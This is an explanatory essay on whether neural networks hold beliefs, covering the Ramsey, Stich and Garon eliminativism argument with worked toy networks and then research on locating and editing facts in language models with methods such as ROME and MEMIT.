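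Under this definition, the idle unit represents the starter's price. The number 710 also represents a raised switch, but only if the readout uses the right key. If the key were 89, the nearest multiple would be 712, which is 2 away, so 710 would mean that the switch is down. If a researcher chooses the readout, the state has that content for the researcher. The content belongs to the system itself only if the readout is part of the system, as the person's own report is.

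Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish states that merely carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. They think each notion suits different research and don't choose between them. Whether a format is usable depends on what is reading it. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the visual system needs many more stages of processing to extract that information. Neuroscientists often call information "explicit" if one further step is enough to extract it.

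If we take the reader to be the system's own next stage, a fact about the system determines which readout counts. The shape tokens in the final layers of the counting network then have no content for the network, because no later stage reads them. The idle unit has none either, though changing a single weight would give it a reader. The encrypted numbers represent switch positions for the whole lamp system if the lamp holds the key. If only an outside owner holds it, the numbers are more like ink on a page. This approach can also be too generous, because if we count all the later stages together as one reader, the input to the counting network already represents the number of shapes. Allowing only one step avoids this, but we need a reason for drawing the line there.

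Many researchers combine the two tests. Lampinen and colleagues treat a pattern as a representation if we can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. This is sensible advice for experiments, and it excludes the idle unit. As an account of content that belongs to the system, though, it has the odd consequence that an encrypted number would begin to represent a switch on the day researchers found the key, although nothing in the machine had changed. The criteria that Geiger and colleagues adopt avoid this because they don't depend on whether we can read the state. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates these criteria for patterns of activation.

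Whether a system uses some information doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. This is the best reason here for thinking that a state has content of its own, but use alone doesn't determine what that content is. Baker and colleagues point out that finding the brain activity that makes a frog snap at prey did not settle the dispute over what that activity represents. They add that a system could plausibly have representations of all three kinds without having a mind or any beliefs.

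## The argument that distributed networks contain no beliefs

A network may carry and use information without having any beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, people have no beliefs either.

Their claim is conditional, because they thought it was too early to tell whether human memory works this way. They also pointed out that the argument can be reversed, since someone who is certain that people have beliefs can conclude that these networks are the wrong model of people. This reply doesn't apply to the artificial networks themselves. If having a belief requires a certain kind of inner state and a network has no such state, then it has no beliefs, whatever is true of people.

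### Planets and caloric

Ramsey and colleagues treat folk psychology, our everyday understanding of one another, as a theory. We use it to explain and predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires. Eliminativism about belief is the claim that beliefs don't exist, just as witches don't.

A false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but he and Copernicus were describing the same planets. Other false theories are about things that don't exist. Scientists once thought heat was an elastic fluid, caloric, but they later explained heat by the motion of molecules, and nothing in the new theory was enough like a fluid to be caloric. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart, and they admit that each one is a judgment call. To argue that belief is like caloric, they have to show that folk psychology requires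 beliefs to have certain features and that nothing in the network comes close to having them.

Stich had already compared caloric with the symbols in traditional theories of the mind in *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988). Suppose someone believes that the hippie touched the debutante and then changes their mind. A symbolic model represents this change by adding "not" to a stored sentence. Retraining a network to answer "no" instead of "yes" changes weights throughout the network, and generally no identifiable group of units represents the proposition both before and after.

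### What we assume about beliefs

According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology commits us to propositional modularity, the thesis that beliefs are functionally discrete, have contents, and help to cause other mental states and actions.

A functionally discrete belief is one that a person can gain or lose on its own. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needs to know about cars and refrigerators to have this belief, but once he knows about them, he can gain or lose the belief separately. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, notes that this is slightly too strong, because someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets that nobody can ring. With that qualification, she accepts that beliefs are functionally discrete.

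We also generalise about people in terms of what they believe. If people believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and they learn that there is snow in the mountains, they will typically expect the train to be late.

The causal part of the thesis matters most. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether he used the hotel belief, the train belief or both, and that a belief he has held for years may have played no part on this occasion.

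Many older models of memory fit these assumptions. In a semantic network, for instance, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. We can delete one node without changing the others, and see which nodes became active during a search.

### Sixteen sentences about animals

The argument concerns networks that meet three conditions:

- The weights and biases store information in a widely distributed way, so that no particular part holds a given proposition.
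- The hidden units have no comfortable interpretation as symbols.
- The network is a theory of how the mind works, rather than of how the brain carries out some other, symbolic theory.

Without the last condition, a distributed network might be the hardware for a system of inner sentences, and those sentences could be the beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It classified 16 sentences as true or false. The first eight input units encoded a sentence's subject and the other eight encoded its predicate.

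| Subject | Code | True sentences: they have | False sentences: they have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs | 11000011 | fur, paws, fleas, legs | scales, fins |
| Cats | 11001100 | fur, paws, fleas | gills, fins |
| Fish | 11110000 | scales, fins, gills | legs, fleas |

| Feature | Code |
| --- | --- |
| scales | 00110000 |
| fins | 00001100 |
| gills | 00000011 |
| fur | 00001111 |
| paws | 00110011 |
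| legs | 00111100 |
| fleas | 00111111 |

They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

The task needs a hidden layer for the same reason as the staircase lamp. The code for *legs* combines the codes for *scales* and *fins*, so switching on the two *fins* units turns "dogs have scales", which is false, into "dogs have legs", which is true. In a network without hidden units, switching them on would therefore have to raise the output unit's total. But it would also have to lower the total, because it turns "fish have scales", which is true, into "fish have legs", which is false.

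Network A gave the right answer to some sentences that were not in its training set. It accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues mention this in reply to critics who said such networks can't generalise.

However, the codes allow a network with just two hidden units to get these answers right by counting. Every feature that dogs and cats have in the table switches on four or six units, and every feature they lack switches on two. For fish, the features they have switch on two units, and the features they lack switch on four or six. Both hidden units receive the same total: 1 for each active feature unit, plus 2 for each of the third and fourth subject units, which are active only for fish. Unit A comes on if the total is above 3.5, and unit B if it is above 7.5. The output is "true" when A is on and B is off, as for the lamp.

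| Sentence | Total | A | B | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs have scales | 2 | 0 | 0 | false |
| Dogs have fur | 4 | 1 | 0 | true |
| Dogs have fleas | 6 | 1 | 0 | true |
| Fish have fins | 6 | 1 | 0 | true |
| Fish have legs | 8 | 1 | 1 | false |
| Fish have fleas | 10 | 1 | 1 | false |

This counting network answers all sixteen training sentences correctly, along with the two untrained sentences about cats. Network A's weights were set by training, so it may work differently, but its success with new sentences is weak evidence that it learned anything about cats. Ramsey and colleagues presented Network A only as a toy model.

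They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs", which they coded as 11110000 11001000. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added sentence. The counting network need not change at all, because "fish have eggs" gives a total of 7, which the network already accepts.

### Two arguments from the same networks

One argument is that we can't point to a part of Network A that stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute when the network judges that dogs have fur, and each also contributes to other judgments. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it also makes no sense to ask whether that proposition played a role when the network judged something else. In a semantic network, we could check whether the proposition's node was active. If a belief must be able to play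 a role on some occasions but not others, Network A has no beliefs.

The other argument compares different networks. A predicate is projectable if what we learn about some of the things it applies to is a guide to the rest. "Is copper" is projectable because, if several pieces of copper conduct electricity, we can expect other pieces to do so. We can't make the same inference about things on a desk, so "is on the desk" isn't projectable. In folk psychology, we treat "believes that dogs have fur" as projectable, because we expect people who share this belief to have something in common psychologically.

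Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would a network trained on a few more or a few fewer sentences, but each would have different weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that these networks share no projectable features that can be described in connectionist terms, and that to a connectionist the class is "a chaotically disjunctive set". They credit Jerry Fodor with this way of putting the point.

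Anyone defending belief has to answer both arguments, and an answer to one may not help with the other. A network could store each proposition in its own unit but in a different format from every other network. Or networks could share some overall property without having separate parts for separate propositions.

### Where the beliefs might be

Network A may have a separate part for each proposition that we haven't found. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that an onlooker can't locate it, but someone who knew the right addresses could delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must give some reason to expect one. The argument therefore depends on evidence about particular networks, and researchers have since looked for separately stored facts in language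 models.

Another suggestion is that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden layer. Given "dogs have fur", Network A's four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than these patterns do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if you haven't thought about it until now, while a network like theirs has only one hidden pattern at a time.

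The counting network raises a further problem, because "dogs have fur" and "fish have fins" both produce the hidden pattern (1, 0), so the pattern doesn't identify the proposition. Including the input units in the pattern would distinguish the two, but only because the inputs differ, and the enlarged pattern would last only as long as the question.

Some critics therefore identify the lasting belief with a disposition. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby, and Network A is always disposed to produce a certain pattern when it receives "dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but deny that they can act separately, as Clouseau's beliefs do. The same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions, so there is no fact about which of them contributed to a given answer and which did not.

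Egan replies that symbolic theories have a similar difficulty, because people have too many lasting beliefs for each to have its own stored sentence. You presumably believed yesterday that a bus is heavier than a spoon, though you may never have considered it. Defenders of a language of thought treat such beliefs as dispositions too, and according to Egan they have not explained how these dispositions come to play a part in reasoning. Egan's reply is a fair reason not to require a separate item for every belief, but it doesn't remove the problem. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are the kind a symbolic theory would store, and Network A stores nothing in that way.

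### Forgetting one thing about dogs

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, took the argument to rest on the general principle that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then so are all the other representations they encode. They presented a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey replied that no feature of their network was both truly distributed and causally discrete.

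We can see both sides of this dispute in a network without hidden units. It can't learn all sixteen sentences, but it can learn the eleven about dogs and cats. Suppose the weights from the units for *dogs*, together with the bias, contribute −10, and those for *cats* do the same. The weights from the units for *scales* contribute 8, and those for *fins* and *gills* contribute 6 each. The other features are combinations of these three, so *fur* contributes 6 + 6 = 12. The answer is "true" if the total is above zero. Now we lower the contribution of *dogs* from −10 to −13 by changing only the two weights from units that are active for dogs but not for cats.

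| Total for dogs having | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fur | 2 | −1 |
| paws | 4 | 1 |
| legs | 4 | 1 |
| fleas | 10 | 7 |
| scales | −2 | −5 |
| fins | −4 | −7 |

The network now answers no to whether dogs have fur, but all its other answers, including those about cats, are unchanged. So Henry's kind of forgetting, the loss of a single belief, is possible even if no part of the network is reserved for the lost proposition.

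However, all of the totals for dogs went down by 3, and the answer for *fur* changed only because its total was the smallest one above zero. Because of how the codes overlap, the total for *fur* always equals the total for *fleas* minus the total for *legs* plus the total for *fins* (10 − 4 − 4 = 2 before the change, and 7 − 1 − 7 = −1 after it), so it can't change alone. The answers are therefore separable even though the totals that produce them are not. Ramsey's reply applies to this network. Giving "dogs have fur" a unit of its own would make its causes separable, but then the network would no longer store it in a distributed way.

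### What the networks could have in common

Smolensky answered the argument from projectability with what he called "a case for belief" in his 1995 paper *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology*. The same small network illustrates how a shared property may be visible only in the weights taken together.

The code for "dogs have fur" switches on input units 1, 2, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15 and 16. A network without hidden units accepts the sentence exactly when the weights from these eight units and the bias add up to more than zero:

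w₁ + w₂ + w₇ + w₈ + w₁₃ + w₁₄ + w₁₅ + w₁₆ + b > 0

The 16 weights and the bias together define a point in a 17-dimensional space. This condition divides the space along a flat boundary, and every network that stores "dogs have fur" lies on the same side, in a region called a half-space. Two of these networks may have no weights in common, but they share this geometric property, which we have described in connectionist terms.

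To be projectable, the property must also support predictions beyond the answer to the sentence that defines it, and it does support some. For example, the total's distance from the boundary works like the strength of a memory, because it predicts how much training the network needs before it changes its answer. Suppose we train a network to reject "dogs have fur", with a learning rate of 0.1. Each correction lowers the eight weights and the bias by 0.1 each, so the total falls by 0.9. A network with a total of 2 needs three corrections and one with a total of 4 needs five, whatever their other weights are.

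We can also predict side effects. "Cats have fur" shares six active units and the bias with "dogs have fur", so its total falls by 0.7 with each correction. In the network above, both totals start at 2. After three corrections, the total for dogs is −0.7 and the total for cats is −0.1, so the network has also stopped accepting that cats have fur.

These are real generalisations about different networks, and they show that different weights don't by themselves make a class chaotic. But they hold only for networks with the same code and learning rule, and they concern the total more than the belief, since they also apply to a network with a total of −2. In networks with hidden layers, the region of weights that gives a certain answer can have a complicated shape. For example, exchanging two hidden units along with all their connections moves the network to a different point in weight space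 without changing any answer.

The generalisations of folk psychology are also mostly about how beliefs combine. Someone who believes that dogs have fur and learns that Rex is a dog will expect Rex to have fur. A network that only accepts or rejects one sentence at a time can't combine beliefs this way, so its place in the half-space makes it more like something with a memory than something with a belief. Still, the claim that such networks share nothing projectable was too strong. Ramsey himself later said he was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel on this point, and revised the original paper's position.

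### Which belief did the work?

Being in the half-space is a cause of the network's answer to "dogs have fur?", at least in the loose sense in which a room's temperature triggers a thermostat, because moving the network across the boundary changes the answer. Clouseau's case requires more than this kind of causation, because his belief about the hotel may contribute to a conclusion about the butler.

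Andy Clark proposed a test for whether a particular belief caused an action, which Stich describes and criticises in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991). The belief caused the action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Clark thought we could apply this test to a network even if its stored beliefs were thoroughly mixed together. Daniel Haybron later developed an account of causation in networks from Clark's. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Haybron argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored information comes from using the same weights for many items, rather than from spreading an item over many weights, and that even shared weights don't rule out such explanations.

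Suppose we ask whether the small network accepts "cats have fur" because it stores "dogs have fur". We have to imagine the network without the information about dogs, and there are several ways to do so:

- If we lower only the two weights that are active for dogs and not for cats, the network still accepts "cats have fur".
- If we use the three training corrections, it doesn't.
- If we make the smallest change that brings the total for dogs down to zero, spread evenly over the eight weights and the bias, the total for cats falls from 2 to about 0.4, so the network still accepts the sentence.

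Clark's test therefore gives no single answer until we choose a way of removing the information. The smallest change is a reasonable choice, but which change is smallest depends on how we measure distance between networks, and nothing in the network requires a particular measure. We are also often vague about what a person would be like without a certain belief, but the vagueness is worse here because mostly the same weights hold the information about dogs and about cats.

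Stich's objection is different and applies to people too. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train to infer that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the train belief wasn't a cause, although it was. Stich adds that such cases are common because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

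Clark's idea can meet this objection if we change the test. Clouseau did not think of the hotel, so we keep that fixed while we remove his belief about the train. He then doesn't reach the conclusion, which is the right result. But this test assumes that thinking of the hotel is a separate event that we can prevent. Network A goes from question to answer in one pass and has no such events. A network that retrieved one fact and then another before reaching a conclusion might have them, even if all the facts were stored in the same weights. So distributed storage alone doesn't rule out an answer to the question about Clouseau. We also need to know how the network retrieves what it stores.

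### How much folk psychology says about the inside

Egan thinks the argument fails even if the network has no separate parts. As she presents it, the argument says that no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, so the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. Folk psychology says that beliefs do play causal roles, so if the mind is such a network, folk psychology is false. Egan objects that the first inference works only if a cause must be a separate part, and Ramsey and colleagues don't argue for that.

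She draws an analogy with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she says geneticists can call a cause even if the chemical structure that realises it has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. The example fits her point poorly, because biologists have traced the disease to a discrete cause, a single changed letter of DNA. But her general point doesn't depend on this example, because the temperature that trips a thermostat is a cause without being a separate part.

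Egan's own view, which she calls minimalism, is that folk psychology is committed to beliefs being inner states that have contents and cause actions and other mental states, but not to any claim about what realises them. As evidence, she notes that children have the concepts of belief and desire by about six or seven, although there is no evidence that they have views about how such states work inside. Adults usually agree about what other people believe, even though few know what a belief is made of.

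Minimalism still rules out some systems, such as a robot that behaves just like a person but whose every movement Martian scientists control remotely. The robot's own beliefs don't cause its behaviour, so its behaviour is no reason to say that it has any. Egan compares the robot to someone who kills under hypnosis, whom a court would not convict of murder. Scott Sehon, in an abstract on PhilArchive, takes the more radical view that everyday explanations of action are not causal. Egan thinks this view conflicts with how people talk and with a large body of research in social psychology, in which people explain behaviour by fears and beliefs as well as by luck.

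Minimalism is a good answer to the demand for separate parts, but it doesn't fully answer the question about Clouseau. Egan accepts something like propositional modularity as a description of beliefs at their own level. If there is a fact about whether Clouseau used the hotel belief or the train belief, something about him must make it true, even if it isn't a single part. Nothing in Network A seems to make such a fact true, though the network doesn't draw inferences at all.

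Martin Davies gave a related argument about concepts in 1991. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, uses one concept twice. Davies thought that our ordinary view of thinking therefore requires a single inner state that operates in both inferences. In Smolensky's coffee example, the pattern for coffee changes with the context, so a network of that kind would have no such state and would not be a thinker. Egan replies that everyday talk about concepts doesn't include a theory of what it takes to master one.

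Clark reached a similar view in his book *Associative Engines*. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark now treated having a concept as having a collection of skills, which need not depend on a common mechanism. Clark also denied that beliefs have to be straightforward causes. To exclude the Martians' robot, he added that a thinker must be able to judge that it once misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich answered that his cat probably could not make such judgments, and that his family would strongly object to the conclusion that the cat had no beliefs.

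Stich concluded from this disagreement that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people assume about belief without investigating it. Studies of everyday ideas about physics had produced surprising results, and he saw no reason to expect that philosophers could discover the principles of folk psychology just by thinking about them.

### From a false theory to no beliefs

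By 1991 Stich also doubted the last step of the argument he had helped to write. Even if folk psychology is wrong about many features of beliefs, we need an account of when a word in a false theory refers to nothing before we can conclude that there are no beliefs.

On a simple description theory, a word refers to whatever fits most of what the theory says, so if nothing fits, the word refers to nothing. Stich points out that if a few errors in a theory were enough to make its terms refer to nothing, hardly anything scientists now talk about would exist, since most current theories probably contain errors. William Lycan preferred a causal account, on which "belief" refers to whatever inner state people have been talking about all along, however wrong they have been about it. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues objected that a causal account would also imply that phlogiston exists, as oxygen under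 another name, and suggested that the right account lay somewhere between the two.

A year later Stich thought that no account of reference was right for the terms of a badly mistaken theory. Philosophers test such accounts against our intuitions about examples, and we have no clear intuitions about examples of this kind. He suggests imagining that scientists give up the claims of a theory you accept, one after another, and asking at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. He found that most people who try this eventually have no clear opinion. If there is no right account, and folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists think, the claim that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false.

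He added that even a definite answer might not matter much. We count varied links between words and things as reference, and other ways of linking them would be just as systematic. Under some of these, "believes that dogs have fur" would apply to many people even if it applied to nobody under ours. The original paper still showed, with Network A, that a system can answer correctly about dogs without any part of it storing the fact that dogs have fur. The objection affects only what we may conclude about belief from facts like these.

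## Whether language models store facts separately

Researchers can now change a language model's answer about a single fact by altering the weights in one layer. Ramsey and colleagues demanded that their critics show evidence of a hidden code with a place for each proposition, and this result looks like such evidence.

### How to edit one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Each layer of the models they studied has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier words, and then a small network with one hidden layer processes the numbers for each word separately. They suspected that these small networks store facts. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, they would:

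1. Find the layers that matter. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers for "Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle". Then repeat the noisy run, restoring one saved pattern at a time, to see which patterns bring "Seattle" back. This is called causal tracing.
2. Compute a key. This is the average pattern in the hidden layer of one small network when the model reaches the end of the name "Space Needle".
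3. Compute a value. A program searches for an output of the small network that would make the model answer "Paris" while leaving its predictions for "Space Needle is a" much the same.
4. Change the weights that lead out of the hidden layer so that the key now produces the value.
5. Ask the edited question, reworded versions of it, and questions about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same.

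They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single pattern in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the small networks. Restoring their contributions at that position brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

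The fourth step has an exact solution. If W is the table of weights, k the key and v the value, the simplest version is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The change to the weights is the wanted output minus the current output, multiplied by the key and divided by the key's squared length. Suppose two hidden units feed one output, which means "Paris" above zero and "Berlin" below it. The weights are 1 and 3, and the key for the Eiffel Tower is (2, 1), so the output is 5. If we want −5, the difference is −10 and the squared length is 5, so we add −2 times the key to the weights, which become −3 and 1.

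| Landmark | Key | Total before | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eiffel Tower | (2, 1) | 5 (Paris) | −5 (Berlin) |
| Brandenburg Gate | (1, −2) | −5 (Berlin) | −5 (Berlin) |
| Louvre | (0, 2) | 6 (Paris) | 2 (Paris) |
| Sacré-Cœur | (1, 1) | 4 (Paris) | −2 (Berlin) |

The edit doesn't change the Brandenburg Gate's total because its key is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's. Sacré-Cœur's key is similar to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit makes the model place Sacré-Cœur in Berlin too. ROME reduces such side effects by accounting for which patterns are common in Wikipedia text, but it can't rule them out.

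If we left Sacré-Cœur out of the table, the edit would look perfect, even though both weights help locate every landmark. So a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored separately. The same was true when we made a small network forget that dogs have fur.

The first results were still impressive. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a falsehood. The model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time on the original prompts, and 96.4 per cent of the time on reworded ones. For similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Inserting the falsehoods through ordinary further training of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow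 physician", Joseph Lister.

However, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so an experimenter has to edit both.

### Where the fact is and where the edit works

If an edit overwrites a fact, it should work best in the layers where the fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. In most layers they found almost no correlation between the tracing result for a fact and the success of editing it there. In layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Layer choice explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and the tracing results explained another 0.1 per cent. Tracing was hardly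 more useful when the researchers tried to erase facts instead of replacing them.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing would then show where information about the Space Needle passes through the model, and editing would show where we can override it. Neither result identifies a single item as the model's record of the fact.

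An inserted fact is closer to a separately stored item. ROME adds one simple table of numbers to the weights, and anyone who kept a copy could subtract it and restore the original model exactly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how the simple form of this addition can help identify the edited layer. So a network can hold a fact that we can add or remove as a unit. But this tells us little about the facts a model has learned, because training doesn't add facts one at a time. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* takes the view that a network enacts its facts rather than storing them, but offers no data. The results on where facts are located are compatible with that view, and also with a model that keeps several partial copies of each fact.

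### What the model concludes from a new fact

Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would also expect to find it in Italy. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether edits carry over to implied facts in this way. *SUIT* (2025) presents a newer editing method and compares it on 100 single edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, and AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect unrelated knowledge.

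| Type of question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same subject under another name | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Logical consequences | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Combined with another fact, first type | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Combined with another fact, second type | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scores like these require someone to decide what follows from an edit, which is easy for Rome and Italy but often difficult. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, therefore built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They trained a small model from scratch on sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some facts made others likely, so that where someone had studied, for example, helped predict their occupation. They compared the edited model with an ideal reasoner that applied the rules of probability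 to counts of the same sentences.

In one case, Hase and colleagues edited the model to change which university a woman named Grace Stone Coates had attended. The edit should also have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't give the new occupation. Across all cases where an edit should have changed a second answer, the model gave the edited fact 100 per cent of the time and the right second answer 1 per cent of the time. This model had only 83 million weights, and even before editing it didn't handle words such as "not" and "true" consistently. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

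Larger models also have trouble with "not" after editing. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, making 2,000 edits per dataset. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it should not complete with "English". They also tried editing with the negative statement, that her mother tongue is not English, and testing with the positive prompt. The figures below show how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer after editing with MEMIT.

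| Dataset | Positive edit, positive prompt | Positive edit, negative prompt | Negative edit, positive prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

An ideal method would score high in the first column and close to zero in the other two. Liu and colleagues conclude that all the methods fail on all four datasets, but this overstates the result for negative prompts on Wiki-Counterfact, where the edited answer was rare. On the other three datasets, the edit often seems to link the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" regardless of what the sentence means. Such a link is neither true nor false, so it is not enough for a belief that Darrieux's mother tongue is English.

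In another test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5 7B whether the edited statements were true or false. After MEMIT edits to Multi-CounterFact, the model completed 93.4 per cent of the sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3 per cent of the statements correctly.

Editing doesn't cause all of the trouble with negation, though. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent unedited models gave the same answer when a prompt was negated in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. Asked what is not the capital of Spain, for example, a model might answer "Madrid". To measure how much harm an edit does, we would have to compare how the model handles the edited fact with how it handles facts it learned in training.

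### After a thousand edits

If a model stored each fact separately, we should be able to change many facts without affecting anything else. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits using several methods on two models with about 7 billion weights each. The edits always worked, but three of the five combinations of model and method fell to roughly chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, scoring between 21 and 28 per cent. One method, MEMIT, did little damage to one of the models, Qwen2.5, whose score fell only from 62.75 to 60.5 per cent.

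Even where the exam score held up, the edits changed how Qwen2.5 responded to evidence about unedited facts. In one test, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question. It answered 59.2 per cent of questions correctly before editing and 45.4 per cent after the MEMIT edits. After a gentler kind of retraining that left its exam score unchanged, it answered 47.1 per cent correctly.

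MEMIT had changed weights in five layers. Anand applied the changes to one layer at a time and found almost no effect on a related measure of how much the model relied on documents versus its memory. Removing the changes from any one layer undid about half of the full effect. The damage therefore came from the changes in combination.

This is evidence against separate storage, but it isn't conclusive. A crude edit to one fact could disturb others even if the model stores them separately. The differences between editing methods also show that some of the damage comes from the methods themselves.

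### Whether there is a belief to edit

Hase and colleagues argue that model editing has the same aims as belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should respond to new information. Model editing therefore has the same unsolved problems. If we tell a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to choose. If we tell it that the Moon is made of cheese, we can't say what it should conclude about the rocks the Apollo missions brought back.

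What an agent should conclude also depends on its other beliefs. For instance, a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black, because it is neither black nor a raven. How strong that evidence is depends on how many unseen objects you think there are. We would have to know a good deal about a model's other beliefs before we could call its response to an edit irrational.

There are also reasons to doubt that a model has beliefs that an edit could revise:

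- Its training text has many authors, so it may imitate different people in different contexts without a settled view of its own. An edit doesn't specify whose view should change.
- It may be more like a database, in which case its builders, and not the model, are responsible for any contradictions.
- Making one answer more probable may have nothing to do with revising a belief. Training on a fixed body of text never requires a model to replace an old fact with a new one and work out the consequences.
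- A model can express 80 per cent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by writing "I am 80% sure". An edit might change one and leave the other alone.

Hase and colleagues don't think any of these doubts is decisive. Later training rewards many models for true and consistent answers, which creates some pressure toward a single view. There is also evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which is a little like rational belief revision.

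These doubts make a failed edit hard to interpret. If a surgeon stimulated a patient's brain to make them say "Rome" whenever anyone mentioned the Eiffel Tower, the patient might still conclude nothing about Italy. We would blame the operation rather than infer that the patient had never had beliefs about the tower. Similarly, the editing results show that these methods rarely produce anything like a new belief, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the model had a belief before the edit.

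### One mechanism for many questions

In 1990, Martin Davies described tacit knowledge, which doesn't require a separately stored sentence. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the idea and applies it to language models. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written in it somewhere, as in a database. It merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit, however it arrives at them. Tacit knowledge lies between these and requires the system's answers to have a common internal cause that corresponds to what they have in common in meaning.

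Suppose a network correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or one mechanism, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", might produce both answers. We can find out by intervening on the network. Changing a common factor changes both answers, while changing one memorised response leaves the other as it was. This test also gives an answer to W. V. Quine, who asked how we could tell which set of rules guides a speaker when several sets fit the speaker's behaviour.

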